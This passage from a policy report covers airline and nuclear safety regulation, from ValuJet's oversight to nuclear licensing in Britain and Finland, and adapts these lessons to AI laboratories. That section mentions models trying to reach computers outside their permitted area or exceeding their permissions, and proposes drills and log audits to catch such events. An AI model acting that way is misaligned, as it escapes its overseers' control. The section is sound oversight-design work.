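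The Atlanta office reached similar conclusions independently. On 22 February it began 120 days of intensive inspection. In the first week ValuJet had 132 maintenance delays, three times its weekly average for January, and the number of postponed repairs rose almost fivefold. Probably either inspectors found existing faults or mechanics began to record what they had previously let pass, since the aircraft can hardly have deteriorated that much in a few weeks. In either case, ValuJet's earlier figures had made its maintenance look better than it was.

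On 29 February three FAA inspectors signed a letter to ValuJet's president. They wrote that the airline appeared to have no structure to handle its rapid growth, and that its culture might be "in conflict with operating to the highest possible degree of safety". They cited four events. One aircraft had landed in Atlanta with no fuel in one of its tanks. Another had flown on to Nashville with a landing-gear problem instead of turning back, and had an accident there. Two others had run off runways.

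The letter also stopped ValuJet's growth through a small legal change. An airline's operations specifications are the FAA document that sets out what it may do. ValuJet's had referred to a list of aircraft in the airline's own maintenance manual. Using an existing regulation, the inspectors moved that list and the list of airports into the operations specifications, so ValuJet would need FAA's approval to add to either. One of the three signatories was the principal operations inspector, who later testified that he had had no right to ask ValuJet to slow down. Because the regulation already existed, FAA could have limited growth this way in August 1995, when its staff could no longer keep up, but it did so only six months later. NTSB concluded that by then ValuJet had outgrown its ability to supervise its own maintenance.

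The halt did not affect work already under way in Miami. By 1 May the FAA had made 306 inspections under the new programme, but none at a heavy-maintenance contractor.

### Shutdown and return

Three days after the crash, the FAA's administrator, David Hinson, defended the airline before a Senate committee. "When we say an airline is safe to fly, it is safe to fly," he said, according to FlightGlobal, adding that there was no grey area. But in February, his own inspectors had treated ValuJet as an intermediate case, allowing it to keep flying but not to grow.

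Five weeks later ValuJet stopped flying. Under a consent order of 18 June 1996, it agreed to suspend all passenger service until the FAA found it qualified to hold its certificate, and to pay the FAA $2 million for the cost of the investigation. By then inspectors had visited some of the contractors and found that ValuJet had failed to audit two of them, that one was using out-of-date ValuJet check sheets, and that one could not document its mechanics' training on the DC-9.

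The FAA gave the certificate back on 29 August, and ValuJet resumed flights on 30 September. Before that, the FAA had checked the records and condition of each aircraft due to fly, and had required ValuJet to retrain and retest all its pilots, revise its maintenance programme and hire more maintenance managers. ValuJet had also sharply reduced the number of contractors it used. It would resume with one configuration of the DC-9 instead of the previous 11, so mechanics would have fewer differences to remember.

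ValuJet had been operating 51 aircraft when it shut down. It was to restart with up to nine and add up to six more "over the next few days". The limit made the airline much smaller, but FAA could learn very little from a few days of flying about whether the new management worked. The checks on aircraft, pilots and procedures before the restart were the real test, and FAA also promised closer supervision afterwards. In July 1997 ValuJet announced plans to merge with another airline, AirTran Airways.

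### What growth and outsourcing contributed

The usual lesson of the crash is that ValuJet grew too fast and the regulator let it. NTSB's finding on probable cause is more specific and does not mention growth. It named three causes:

- SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the unused generators properly before it handed them to ValuJet.
- ValuJet failed to oversee its contract maintenance programme properly, so as to ensure that contractors complied with requirements on maintenance, maintenance training and hazardous materials.
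- FAA failed to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in class D cargo holds.

The NTSB also identified several contributing factors. The FAA had not adequately monitored ValuJet's heavy maintenance, including the airline's oversight of its contractors, or SabreTech's repair station certificate. The agency also had not responded adequately to earlier fires caused by oxygen generators. ValuJet had not made sure that its employees and its contractors' employees were suitably trained and knew that the airline did not carry hazardous materials.

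According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), the NTSB listed ValuJet's failings among the main causes only after a board member, John Goglia, proposed it at the final meeting. The staff had listed them as contributing factors.

The third cause was unrelated to ValuJet's age or size, because any airline with a class D hold ran the same risk. The NTSB had recommended fire protection for these holds in 1988, and it concluded that flight 592 would probably not have crashed with such equipment. The FAA knew of five fires that oxygen generators had started between 1986 and 1994, one of which destroyed an American Trans Air DC-10 on the ground in Chicago. The NTSB also cited a case in which a passenger flight of Continental Airlines, a much older company, had carried generators removed during maintenance.

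Outsourcing was closer to the cause, although the NTSB accepted that airlines can contract out many functions successfully if they supervise the work. ValuJet did supervise SabreTech to some extent, but it did not fully follow up on the problems it found. One of its three representatives there noticed generators without caps, told the mechanics that the generators were dangerous and had them moved. He did not ask for caps or find out where the boxes went next. ValuJet had also audited SabreTech in February 1996, and at the time of the crash it was still waiting for a written reply to the faults it had listed.

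ValuJet's growth may explain why it did not notice that the caps were missing. A company that is adding an aircraft every two weeks has little management time to follow up on a contractor's paperwork, and the former vice president's evidence supports this account. But it is still an inference, because the NTSB did not compare ValuJet with a slower-growing airline that used the same contractor, and nobody can tell whether ValuJet would have noticed the missing caps if it had had 20 aircraft.

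Closer inspection of SabreTech might not have prevented the fire. The NTSB said only that the FAA "might" have discovered SabreTech's deficiencies if it had examined the firm as closely as it examined ValuJet. Five inspectors who spent five days there after the crash found unlabelled parts, containers of unidentified fluid and no formal training programme for mechanics. An earlier team would probably have found similar problems. However, the FAA's instructions did not require its maintenance inspectors to check how repair shops handled hazardous materials, so they could have completed a full inspection without looking at the practice that led to the fire.

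FAA's February letter did not mention the warning signs that most resembled the accident. A year earlier, a ValuJet ticket agent had accepted a passenger's oxygen cylinder as baggage, believing it was empty. The cylinder was under high pressure. The airport called in FAA security staff, who examined it before it could reach the aircraft, and FAA sent ValuJet a warning letter. In November 1995, ValuJet's maintenance training manager wrote in an internal memo that staff were shipping hazardous company materials improperly. The four events that FAA cited in February concerned fuel, landing gear and runways. They were good reasons to doubt the airline, but they suggested that the next accident would result from how its aircraft were flown.

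### What FAA changed afterwards

On the day ValuJet stopped flying, Hinson ordered a 90-day review of the FAA's inspections. The review team reported on 16 September 1996 with 31 recommendations on the certification and growth of new airlines, the targeting of inspections, contracting out, guidance for inspectors, and staffing. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA intended to limit new airlines' growth rates and their use of outside maintenance firms.

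FAA quickly changed some of its rules on contractors. An airline now had to name its main maintenance contractors in its operations specifications and audit each one before FAA approved the contractor. FAA also told its local offices to inspect these contractors themselves, but officials told NTSB that this meant a single visit. NTSB recommended that FAA supervise maintenance equally closely whether an airline did it in-house or paid someone else.

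Progress on growth and staffing was slower. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on Status of the Federal Aviation Administration's 90-Day Safety Review* (1998) reported that eighteen months after the review, the government had carried out nine of its 31 recommendations, and 12 of the remaining 22 were behind schedule. FAA had hired 146 more safety inspectors and 74 support staff in one year. It had also begun enforcing its certification procedure, in which an applicant must meet set requirements at each of three "gates" before FAA does further work on the application.

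The unfinished recommendations included those most relevant to ValuJet's case. FAA expected to finish its plan for managing new airlines' growth by the end of March 1998, and to have closer supervision of every airline's first five years in place by October 1999. It had postponed replacing the staffing model from December 1997 to June 1999. The Office of Inspector General also found that FAA managers had marked four recommendations as complete without achieving what the review team intended, and FAA reopened all four. In one case, managers had counted a trial in a single region as a national reform.

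The delay was partly because the FAA had decided to rebuild its inspection system instead of patching it. It worked with Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, to analyse how it certified and inspected airlines, then began work on the Air Transportation Oversight System. Under the new system, inspectors would have a yearly plan for each airline and would move to different parts of its operation as the data showed new risks. Nobody had matched the 1,471 inspections to ValuJet's weak areas, and the new system addressed that fault.

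The Inspector General counted the reforms FAA had finished but did not test whether inspectors had become quicker to recognise an airline growing faster than its managers could handle. Ten years later the transportation secretary announced further measures to improve FAA's inspections and appointed an independent team to examine the agency's safety culture. The team made 13 recommendations, according to an article by two of its members published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). FAA's supervision of airlines evidently still needed work, but the review was about airlines in general and does not show whether FAA would have handled another ValuJet better.

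## What can be seen of safety culture before operation begins?

FAA inspectors judged ValuJet while it was already carrying passengers. Nuclear regulators meet a company much earlier, when it has a design, a building site and a growing staff but no fuel. The new reactor cannot release radioactivity for several years, during which inspectors can watch how the company makes decisions and deals with mistakes. They then have to work out how much of this behaviour will continue once the reactor is running.

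### The American study of 1984

By the early 1980s, five American nuclear projects had become notorious for faulty design or construction: Marble Hill, Midland, Zimmer, South Texas and Diablo Canyon. Congress ordered the NRC to study how to prevent such failures. *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (Altman, Ankrum and Brach, 1984) presents the NRC staff's findings.

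The study's main evidence was a comparison of six nuclear plant projects. Marble Hill, South Texas and Diablo Canyon had suffered major failures, while Vogtle, St Lucie 2 and Palo Verde apparently had not. The study also used a consulting firm's analysis of Zimmer and a partial review of Midland.

The teams wanted to know why each project had gone well or badly, so they paid less attention to manuals and records than to managers' attitudes, staffing and the flow of information. NRC's *Quality Assurance Case Study Working Paper Case B* (1983) describes a visit to an unnamed plant with no history of major problems. Six assessors worked in pairs on engineering, construction and quality assurance, the planned checks meant to give confidence that a plant will work as designed. They held about 50 interviews over five days at the site, then presented their findings to the company's officers for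 comment.

Altman and colleagues concluded that the major failures came from utility managers who had not kept control of their projects. Some workmanship was poor, but mainly because of bad management, which could leave workers without tools or make them redo work after design changes. Inexperience was a partial cause. One chief executive called his company's first planned nuclear plant "just another tea kettle", and several utilities that had successfully built fossil-fuel plants ran their first nuclear project in much the same way.

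The evidence on inexperience is suggestive at best. Of the four troubled projects with a full analysis, three were their owners' first reactors, compared with one of the three successful projects. If first-time owners were distributed at random among these seven projects, a split at least that uneven would occur 37 per cent of the time. The NRC also chose Palo Verde specifically to learn how a first-time owner had apparently succeeded.

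The teams knew before they began which projects had failed, and this may have influenced their judgements. Pacific Gas and Electric had never managed nuclear construction before Diablo Canyon, and Altman and colleagues listed it as inexperienced in that role. Florida Power and Light had only overseen other firms' work on its three earlier reactors before it became construction manager at St Lucie 2, yet Altman and colleagues judged the role consistent with its experience. The different ratings may be justified, because Florida Power and Light shared the work with an experienced contractor. But an assessor who did not know how the projects had turned out might have rated both companies the same.

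The NRC's staff also blamed their own agency. When it granted the construction permits, it had examined the applicants' engineering and finances but had not adequately examined whether they could manage the job. Some of the utilities that received permits would not have qualified under 1984 standards. When the company behind one troubled project sought to restart it, the NRC asked the company to demonstrate its ability and set hold points, which are steps that a licensee may not pass until the regulator agrees. These demands were stricter than those the company had met to get its original permit.

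### The proposal for a conditional permit

Congress asked the NRC to consider giving construction permits only to companies that demonstrated they could manage quality assurance themselves. Taken literally, this would have been circular, because a first-time owner would need a permit before it could demonstrate that ability on a construction project.

Altman and colleagues recommended splitting the demonstration into two parts. Before granting a permit, the NRC would examine the applicant's managers and their nuclear experience, with advice from a board of outsiders that might include utility managers, insurers and bankers who finance nuclear projects. After granting it, the NRC would require an audit about every two years to check that the company was managing the work well. A poor audit result could lead to enforcement action, and a second could lead to suspension of the permit.

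For supporters of early checks, the best example was the Zimmer nuclear plant. The NRC had halted safety-related construction there because the owners' checks could not show that the plant met NRC rules. Proving it afterwards would have cost so much that the owners apparently gave up and decided to convert the plant to coal. An audit two years into the work might have found the problem while it was still cheap to correct. But the NRC had no established method for judging in advance whether a company's managers were capable, and its staff admitted that they would have to develop one.

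The Commission put off its decision. On 20 April 1984 its chairman, Nunzio Palladino, told Congress that the commissioners wanted public comments and would probably need several months to consider the recommendations. The staff had warned that several of them could each use up the whole budget for developing the quality assurance programme. There was also little urgency, because the NRC had no applications for construction permits and expected none soon. The conditional permit therefore remained a staff proposal.

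### What there is to observe

By start-up, a company has already made many decisions in which safety competed with money or time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards, collected advice for this period in *Safety Culture in Pre-operational Phases of Nuclear Power Plant Projects* (2012). One example is a project that stored major safety components badly on site. The components corroded, and the operator later had to keep them under extra surveillance.

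The decision to start building is one of the earliest inspectors can examine. Florida Power and Light began building St Lucie 2 with a nearly complete design and used a nine-month licensing delay to plan the work. Altman and colleagues reported that construction took about half as long as the industry average. A company that starts to pour concrete while its engineers are still designing the systems above it has accepted a risk of later changes. St Lucie 2 had an advantage a new company would lack, because its design closely followed a unit the utility had just finished.

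Inspectors can also check how well bad news reaches a company's directors. At some troubled projects, reports of poor work passed through three or four layers of managers and became much milder on the way. An inspector can take a defect that site staff recorded, such as badly patched concrete, and check what the directors were told about it and when.

Staffing decisions leave records too. Senior managers at one utility had been warned that the head of quality assurance might try to build an "empire", and they repeatedly refused his requests for more inspectors. It turned out that he had needed them. A regulator may learn more from a list of refused requests than from the number of staff, which means little unless the regulator knows how many the work requires.

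Training can be judged by whether people understand what their work is for. The IAEA recommends short pre-job briefings on how the day's work affects nuclear safety. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *SafePhase* (2015), how well subcontractors understand this affects their attitude to safety and how they perceive deviations. An inspector can ask a welder what a pipe will do once the plant is running and what he would do if a weld looked wrong.

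Every large project has construction defects, so how a company responds to them is better evidence of its safety culture than how many there are. At the plant in the NRC's working paper, staff handled 1,389 requests for design changes and 463 reports of work that did not meet requirements in seven weeks. The assessors thought there might be a weakness in the design process but still judged the project sound. At Midland, by contrast, inspectors found that problems kept recurring because the company had not corrected their root causes or checked whether a fault found in one place also existed elsewhere.

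### Two cases from Finland

Control of contractors was the main issue at Olkiluoto 3, the first reactor of the EPR design. Its owner, Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), already ran two reactors on the site. But most of the subcontractors had not worked to nuclear standards in many years, if ever, according to World Nuclear News' *New operation date for Olkiluoto 3*.

*STUK's views on operating experiences from construction and commissioning phases* (Routamo, 2023) is an account from inside Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK). In 2005 workers poured the concrete slab under a reactor building. Several organisations had helped specify and test the mixture, and STUK was following the work carefully. During the pour somebody changed the mixture, partly because the pumps kept clogging. TVO and STUK learned of the change months later, when the test results for the finished concrete arrived.

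STUK stopped concreting while it looked for the source of excess water in some batches, and in 2006 it investigated how the project managed its subcontractors. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the four-month investigation criticised both TVO and the supplier, Areva NP, for giving subcontractors too little guidance. KHL's *Further reactor delays* (2008) quotes STUK's finding that the supplier consortium had "not fully complied with expectations concerning a good safety culture". According to Routamo, the companies lacked a shared understanding of how people in the nuclear industry should work, including following procedures and reporting deviations promptly.

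The delay in reporting the change is better evidence about safety culture than the change itself, since changing a mixture to unblock a pump may be harmless. People on the site knew of the change at once, but the two organisations with most responsibility for safety did not. STUK had this evidence about 17 years before the reactor began regular production in 2023. The evidence did not show that the finished plant would be unsafe. Routamo credits overlapping checks by the manufacturers, the supplier, TVO, outside inspectors and STUK with finding and correcting the deviations.

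Fennovoima was a first-time applicant that planned to build a Russian-supplied reactor in northern Finland. STUK audited the company while it waited for a construction permit, and the Finnish public broadcaster Yle obtained a copy of the audit. Workers told STUK that managers had pressured or sidelined them, and had even "smoked out" people who drew attention to safety concerns or questionable practices. Fennovoima denied the allegations. It needed a satisfactory audit to qualify for the permit, which it hoped to get in 2018.

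These accounts show that a regulator can find evidence about how a company treats its staff before the company has built its reactor. They do not prove that Fennovoima punished people for raising concerns, since employees who lose an argument at work may describe it unfairly. Fennovoima cancelled its contract for the plant and withdrew its permit application in 2022, so it never became an operator and nobody can compare the audit with how it would have run the plant.

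### Methods of assessment

The IAEA warns that most methods for assessing safety culture were designed for operating plants and need changes before they can be used at earlier stages. It recommends that assessment teams include people trained in behavioural science and compare evidence from several sources, because each method can mislead on its own.

**Document review** is inexpensive and easy to repeat. It shows whether a company has thought about who is responsible for what. But Altman and colleagues found that managers at some projects failed to carry out written quality programmes that the NRC had approved. A new company can also hire a consultant to write an excellent manual. Records that staff made for their own use, such as refused budget requests or dated defect reports, are harder to produce for show.

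**Interviews** can bring out things nobody wrote down, as they did at Fennovoima, but the answers depend on who is in the room and what people think will happen to them afterwards. In the NRC working paper, the project's general manager said the company did not penalise employees when problems arose, while another interviewee said it was not afraid to dismiss people for poor performance. Both statements can be true, but a worker deciding whether to report his own mistake needs to know which applies to him. Assessors would learn more from a worker who had reported a mistake.

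**Surveys** reach far more people and can be anonymous. Eskom, the South African utility, adapted a survey from its operating plant for use while designing a new project, according to the IAEA. But an average score can hide a small unhappy group, which may be the one that runs the safety tests. Managers can also tell staff that a poor result would delay the permit. In a company that doubles in size every year, half of the staff will have joined since the last survey.

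**Observation of meetings** lets assessors see how managers respond when someone raises a problem. The British project at Hinkley Point C offers an example at board level. However, people may behave better while an inspector is watching, or settle difficult matters privately beforehand. Most meetings also involve no hard choice between safety and schedule, so seeing one takes some luck. One remedy is to reconstruct a difficult decision from the previous year using minutes, messages and separate interviews with the people who took part.

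**Independent review** brings in people who have seen other projects and have no stake in this one. At two of the troubled American projects, an outside body of pressure vessel inspectors found improper pipework, which helped the NRC realise how widespread the problems were. The New Unit Assistance Industry Working Group's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) now gives the nuclear industry a guideline for such reviews, and the new operator at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates later went through readiness reviews. A reviewer whom the company chooses and pays may hold back criticism for fear of losing a client, which is why Altman and colleagues wanted the NRC to set the criteria for auditors' independence.

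Reviewers may also give credit for having a system rather than for its results. An IAEA team that visited Olkiluoto 3 before start-up listed the plant's regular assessments of its supplier's safety culture as a good practice. The praise was reasonable, but a regulator would also want to know what the assessments had found and what the supplier had changed.

Performance indicators need similar caution. Large projects usually count injuries, delays and costs. A site with no injuries can still be installing the wrong valves, so the IAEA recommends adding measures of quality and nuclear safety, such as the backlog of corrective actions and the number of deficiencies that staff and contractors report.

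### Do early assessments predict later safety?

Neither the American study nor the IAEA's guidance shows that a company with a good assessment before start-up has fewer incidents afterwards. Altman and colleagues stated that they did not measure how construction quality affects safety, cover operating plants, or develop a way to measure whether a quality assurance programme works. The IAEA recommends "validated" assessments of safety culture, but its advice on assessment does not explain how to validate one for a plant that has not started operating.

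Palo Verde is a reason to doubt that careful preparation and construction predict a well-run start-up. Its owner, Arizona Public Service, prepared for its first reactor with great care. It recruited people with nuclear experience, studied what had gone wrong elsewhere, created a separate nuclear division and gave all the main construction roles to one experienced contractor. But the company handled start-up itself and initially put a vice president with only fossil-fuel experience in charge of operations. Inspectors later found four areas that warranted enforcement action, three of them in start-up.

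A proper test would score many companies before start-up and then check whether those with low scores had more incidents, with different people doing the scoring and the counting. This would be difficult because few companies build reactors. Regulators also order weak companies to improve. If a company does, it will operate safely despite its low score, and the assessment will look wrong even though it was useful.

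Regulators cannot know how far to trust a pass until a study compares assessment results with what firms did later. Suppose that half of all applicants are safe and that an assessment passes 90 per cent of them. If it also passes 60 per cent of the unsafe applicants, because they have learned what assessors like to see, a pass raises the probability that a firm is safe only from 50 to 60 per cent. If it passes 20 per cent of the unsafe applicants, the probability rises to 82 per cent.

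A failure is more informative than a pass. Even with the weaker assessment, a firm that fails has only a 20 per cent chance of being safe. So a regulator could reasonably treat a failure as grounds for delaying a company, while giving much less weight to a pass. The NRC's assessors were similarly cautious about the plant they admired, writing that their findings did not guarantee that it would avoid a major quality problem.

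### What an AI regulator could observe before a large training run

An AI laboratory preparing its first large training run is in some ways like a utility with a half-built plant. Its staff already train smaller models, test them and protect them from theft, so assessors can observe their behaviour before the most hazardous work begins. The nuclear methods would need adapting, and the evidence for them comes from power plants, so the case for using them at AI laboratories rests on analogy. A visit on the NRC's scale, with six assessors and 50 interviews in a week, would be practical at most laboratories. In a firm of 100 people, the interviews would cover half the staff, although managers might then guess who had said what.

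Decisions to stop work are a good place to begin. At the plant in the NRC working paper, the company had shut down a contractor's entire operation about six times, and quality control staff gave roughly half of those orders. An AI regulator could ask a laboratory to list every time someone paused a training run, test or release for safety reasons, along with who gave the order, what the laboratory gave up by pausing, and who allowed work to resume. The list should leave out stops for broken hardware, because the laboratory could not have continued that work anyway.

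A new laboratory may never have had a reason to halt a run, so the regulator could ask it to rehearse doing so on a small model. One evening, the engineer on duty receives a realistic report that the model has tried to reach a computer outside its permitted area. Assessors watch whether the engineer can halt the run alone or must first reach a founder who is travelling. A laboratory that expects the exercise will do better than usual, so the regulator should not announce the date.

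To see how managers handle staff concerns, inspectors could choose several raised during the past year and follow each one from the first message to the final decision. They should compare the employee's wording with the version that reached the head of the company. They should also interview former employees and people whose concerns were rejected. A good laboratory will sometimes reject a concern, but it should be able to explain why, and the person who raised it should still be getting interesting work.

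For small incidents, the regulator could compare the laboratory's incident register, where staff report them, with its automatic computer logs. Suppose inspectors take 30 events from the logs, such as a model exceeding its permissions or an employee copying restricted files, and find ten in the register. Staff are then reporting about a third of such events, which in the earlier example was enough to make an unsafe firm look like a safe one. For each of the ten, inspectors should also note how long the news took to reach someone who could stop the work, a delay that lasted months at Olkiluoto 3.

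## How did Britain license a company that had never run a reactor?

In November 2012 Britain licensed a company that had never run a reactor to build and operate two at Hinkley Point in Somerset. NNB Generation Company (NNB GenCo) belonged to the energy firms EDF and Centrica. It applied in July 2011, after two years of meetings with staff from ONR, the nuclear regulator. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this was the first new site licence for a British nuclear power station in 25 years. Over more than three years, ONR spent the equivalent of 6,000 staff days on the company, or roughly eight or nine people working full time.

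### The licence and its 36 conditions

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids installing or operating a reactor without a nuclear site licence. According to ONR's *Sizewell C Licensing* (2022), a licence covers one named company at one defined site. It has no expiry date, so it can last from the start of construction until the company has dismantled the plant and cleared the site.

ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence. Most require the licensee to make and carry out adequate arrangements for a particular subject, such as training, emergencies or incidents. The same conditions can therefore apply to an office full of engineers and, many years later, to a running power station. But inspectors have to use a great deal of judgement to decide what is "adequate", so a new company can't tell from the conditions alone what will pass.

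ONR publishes guides to what it expects, and NNB GenCo learned much of the rest in meetings. ONR's *NNB GenCo Organisational Capability Arrangements* (2012), the main record of how ONR judged the company, lists about 50 meetings on organisation alone between July 2009 and August 2012. The inspector who wrote the report used these meetings to influence the company as well as monitor it. This probably improved the organisation, but it also meant ONR was judging something it had helped design. A second inspector reviewed the report and a more senior one accepted it, though both worked for ONR.

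ONR's *Licence Condition Arrangements* (2012) describes how NNB GenCo sorted the 36 licence conditions into two groups. The company needed working arrangements for the 21 that applied to design, purchasing and construction. For the other 15, which mostly concerned commissioning, operation and decommissioning, ONR accepted a commitment to develop detailed arrangements in time. The company therefore received a licence to "install and operate" two reactors before it had detailed arrangements for operating them.

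### What the inspectors had to go on

The assessor treated three of NNB GenCo's documents as an "organisational safety case". The management prospectus described how the company would manage safety and who would be responsible for it. A company manual covered governance in more detail, and the nuclear baseline listed safety-related posts.

The assessor checked some of these claims against other records. According to the prospectus, safety formed part of every board meeting. The assessor looked at a sample of agendas and minutes and found that a safety message came first on the agenda and that the minutes recorded the discussion of it. But the monthly performance report to the board covered industrial safety, which means protecting workers from ordinary accidents, and did not deal explicitly with nuclear safety. The company had noticed this and was changing the report.

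ONR had earlier complained that the board lacked independent members. NNB GenCo responded by appointing three non-executive directors with experience in nuclear safety, construction and strategy. The assessor welcomed the way they challenged the board and thought they had helped it think more strategically. But the non-executive director for strategy was also a senior executive at EDF Energy, EDF's British business, so at least one of the three seems not to have been independent of the owners.

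A senior ONR inspector watched the board meet on 25 April 2012. The inspector saw that directors understood their shared responsibility for nuclear safety, that everyone was encouraged to contribute, and that they challenged one another appropriately. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one meeting, held in a week when the assessor was also interviewing directors.

The assessor also attended the board's safety committee in December 2011, the first time the new director with nuclear experience chaired it, and thought it too early to judge how strongly the committee would challenge the company. The assessor found that outside members robustly questioned the company's papers at the separate nuclear safety committee, which ONR requires every licensee to have.

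NNB GenCo had surveyed its staff twice about nuclear safety. ONR noted that the company had used the results to decide what to work on next, but ONR published neither the questions nor the answers, so outsiders can't tell what the surveys found. The assessor had better evidence about training, having attended several sessions and been "very impressed" by their quality and their effect on participants.

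Two functions mattered most for a company that would buy its reactors from others. One was the design authority, the group of engineers who review the design, accept or reject changes and maintain the safety case. By July 2012 the company had filled 87 per cent of the group's posts. It had also checked every post in the company for weaknesses, such as work that depended on a single person, and the assessor considered this good practice. ONR's guidance expects a design authority to report directly to the board. At NNB GenCo its head reported to the project director, who sat on the board but was responsible both for accepting the design and for getting the plant built. ONR considered this arrangement sufficient for the time being.

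NNB GenCo also had to be an intelligent customer for the work it bought. It had given 62 posts a formal role in this and had written a policy and detailed guidance. But it had signed few contracts, so ONR was judging a plan for supervising contractors, with almost no actual supervision to examine. The assessor sampled two contracts. Of the large series of contracts for equipment important to nuclear safety, the company had awarded only one in full, and that was for groundwork with no nuclear safety significance.

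### Could the owners override the licensee?

A licensee has to control what happens on its site, even if other companies pay for everything. NNB GenCo belonged to a holding company owned 80 per cent by EDF and 20 per cent by Centrica. If the project ran late or over budget, these owners might want to overrule NNB GenCo.

Besides investing, EDF would design the plant, and EDF companies would second to NNB GenCo all its staff below board level. Two of the executive directors were employees of EDF SA, the French parent. ONR raised no objection, because the secondment agreements put these people under NNB GenCo's management. Managers would still be turning down their own employer whenever they refused an EDF request.

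ONR tested NNB GenCo's relationship with its owners mainly through conversations. In April 2012 the assessor spoke to a sample of directors, two representatives of Centrica, and the director who was also a senior executive at EDF Energy. The assessor left confident that the owners understood that NNB GenCo was the "controlling mind" and that they "would not usurp" its authority. The conversations also gave ONR assurance that a shareholder agreement would provide enough money, and a separate ONR report examined the company's finances.

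The board's rules required all directors to agree to any decision with a significant effect on nuclear safety. This gave some protection, because one worried director could block a dangerous choice, but it might also have let a director loyal to an owner block an expensive improvement.

The interviews were a weak test of whether the owners would interfere, because it is easy to promise not to before construction starts and overruns have to be paid for. The ownership also changed. Pashby (2026), in *Hinkley Point C seeking appeal against environmental data transparency tribunal ruling*, names China General Nuclear as the minority owner, alongside EDF, so what Centrica's representatives said in 2012 is no evidence of how their successors would behave.

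### What was unfinished

ONR expects a licensee to have people who can challenge its decisions independently, including an internal regulator. NNB GenCo's challenge team had five members, one of them an acting manager, and the company was recruiting two more. The team was carrying out its planned assessments on time but did not yet act as an internal regulator. It had only begun to attend the meetings where managers took important decisions, and the company still had to identify which meetings those were.

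NNB GenCo also had no formal agreement with EDF SA, which it intended to appoint as architect-engineer. EDF SA would produce the design, manage the early purchasing and keep the detailed knowledge of the plant that NNB GenCo lacked. Without a signed agreement, ONR could not assess how EDF SA would keep its experts competent or guarantee the licensee access to them. The two companies had written specifications dividing the work of reviewing designs, changing them and handling faults, and the assessor accepted these until an agreement was in place.

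ONR could probably accept this arrangement, which a private buyer might have refused from a supplier, because the supplier was also the main owner and had a strong reason to want the plant to work. But that ownership made the licensee even more dependent on the company it was supposed to control.

### "Sufficient for the current stage"

About a dozen times in the report, the assessor judged an arrangement "sufficient for the current stage" of NNB GenCo's development and adequate for granting a licence. At that stage the company had no reactor and no fuel. In its prospectus, it called the nuclear hazards latent, meaning that a mistake in design or manufacture could cause harm many years later. A company in this position needs good engineers and careful buyers, but it would make little sense to require it to employ a full set of reactor operators a decade before it had a reactor.

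This standard risks letting a company keep promising to develop without ever quite catching up. ONR expected progress partly because of impressions, with the assessor citing the enthusiasm and attitudes of staff and a strong "forward momentum". The firmer evidence was that the company had already answered ONR's complaint about the board and had built up its challenge team over two years.

ONR could tolerate the gaps because the licence did not allow NNB GenCo to start building anything important to nuclear safety. The company still needed ONR's permission for that, as well as environmental permits and planning consent, and ONR was assessing the reactor's design separately. Granting the licence also gave ONR more power over the company, which now had to obey 36 conditions, where previously ONR had relied on advice and the threat of refusal. The assessor wrote that the licence would "enhance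 rather than diminish" ONR's ability to influence how the organisation developed.

This is a good argument for licensing early, but early licensing has a drawback that the assessor did not discuss. Once a company has a licence, investors will spend money because of it, and the regulator will find it harder to refuse permission for the next step.

The standard also suits the nuclear industry because a company can grow for years before it receives any fuel and the hazard begins. An AI developer that already trains large models has no such period, so "sufficient for the current stage" would have to mean much more on the day it received its licence.

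### How a hold point works

Condition 19 of the licence, which covers building new plant, gives ONR its power to stop construction. It requires the licensee to make arrangements to control the work. NNB GenCo's arrangements divided construction into about 12 stages, with hold points at the start and between stages. ONR can then require the licensee to get its consent before starting construction or moving to the next stage. If the licensee goes ahead without consent, it breaks its licence.

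ONR calls this a primary power because it comes directly from the licence condition. ONR also has "derived powers", which come from the licensee's own arrangements. NNB GenCo wrote into its procedures that ONR could require its permission for stages of construction, and the licence obliges the company to follow those procedures. ONR can therefore concentrate on the most important steps without approving every one.

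For example, before granting the licence, ONR told NNB GenCo that it intended to make the first pour of concrete important to nuclear safety a hold point, which the company could not pass without ONR's consent. Stopping there makes sense because a faulty foundation is very hard to replace once a reactor building stands on it. ONR bases such a consent on a substantial safety case for the plant. At Hinkley Point it also planned to reassess the company's emergency arrangements and management systems, so the hold point gave ONR a second chance to judge the organisation, with several more years of evidence.

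### Sizewell C

ONR applied a similar standard to Sizewell C in Suffolk, but withheld the licence because of the owners. The company now called Sizewell C Limited applied on 30 June 2020 to build a plant that would copy Hinkley Point C wherever possible. It also copied much of the Hinkley organisation, including its procedures for training and controlling organisational change.

In January 2022 the company began what ONR calls "shadow working", in which an applicant runs itself as though it already held a licence. ONR can watch the company use its procedures, and the company can find out which ones don't work. This partly solves the problem that a new firm has no record, because the company builds up a short one before the decision, though only in rehearsal.

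In July 2022 ONR concluded that the organisation was good enough for a licence but that two obstacles remained. The company did not yet have secure rights to the land, and its shareholders' agreement gave control of key safety and security policies to the holding company instead of the future licensee.

ONR's *Organisational capability proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024) describes this as a risk of undue influence. ONR could identify the risk from the agreement alone, without showing that the holding company had interfered or wanted to. The 2012 assessment of NNB GenCo's organisation does not list the shareholders' agreement among the documents considered. ONR may have become stricter since then, or the Sizewell agreement may have been worse. In either case, a written division of powers is better evidence than an interview because it still applies when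 the people change.

In November 2022, the government decided to invest in the project, and the shareholders then adopted an interim agreement that gave the policies to the future licensee. By February 2023, ONR had reviewed the interim agreement and was satisfied with it. Another agreement would replace it when the main investors committed their money, so ONR also checked the direction that agreement was taking.

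ONR then carried out a "proportionate reassessment" from late 2023 into early 2024. It examined the two obstacles and whatever else had changed, without repeating its earlier work. In 2022 about 250 people worked on the project, and by December 2023 the company had the equivalent of 655 full-time staff. Its quality team had run short of people and fallen behind with planned work. ONR raised formal issues about this and about training, and closed them after the company made progress.

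Inspectors also observed three senior meetings, including a board meeting, and found that the terms of reference of three committees were overdue for review. The company still depended heavily on staff seconded from EDF, although EDF Energy could not cancel the secondments. Its two managing directors became direct employees only in January 2024, and it planned to transfer its core safety staff by April 2025.

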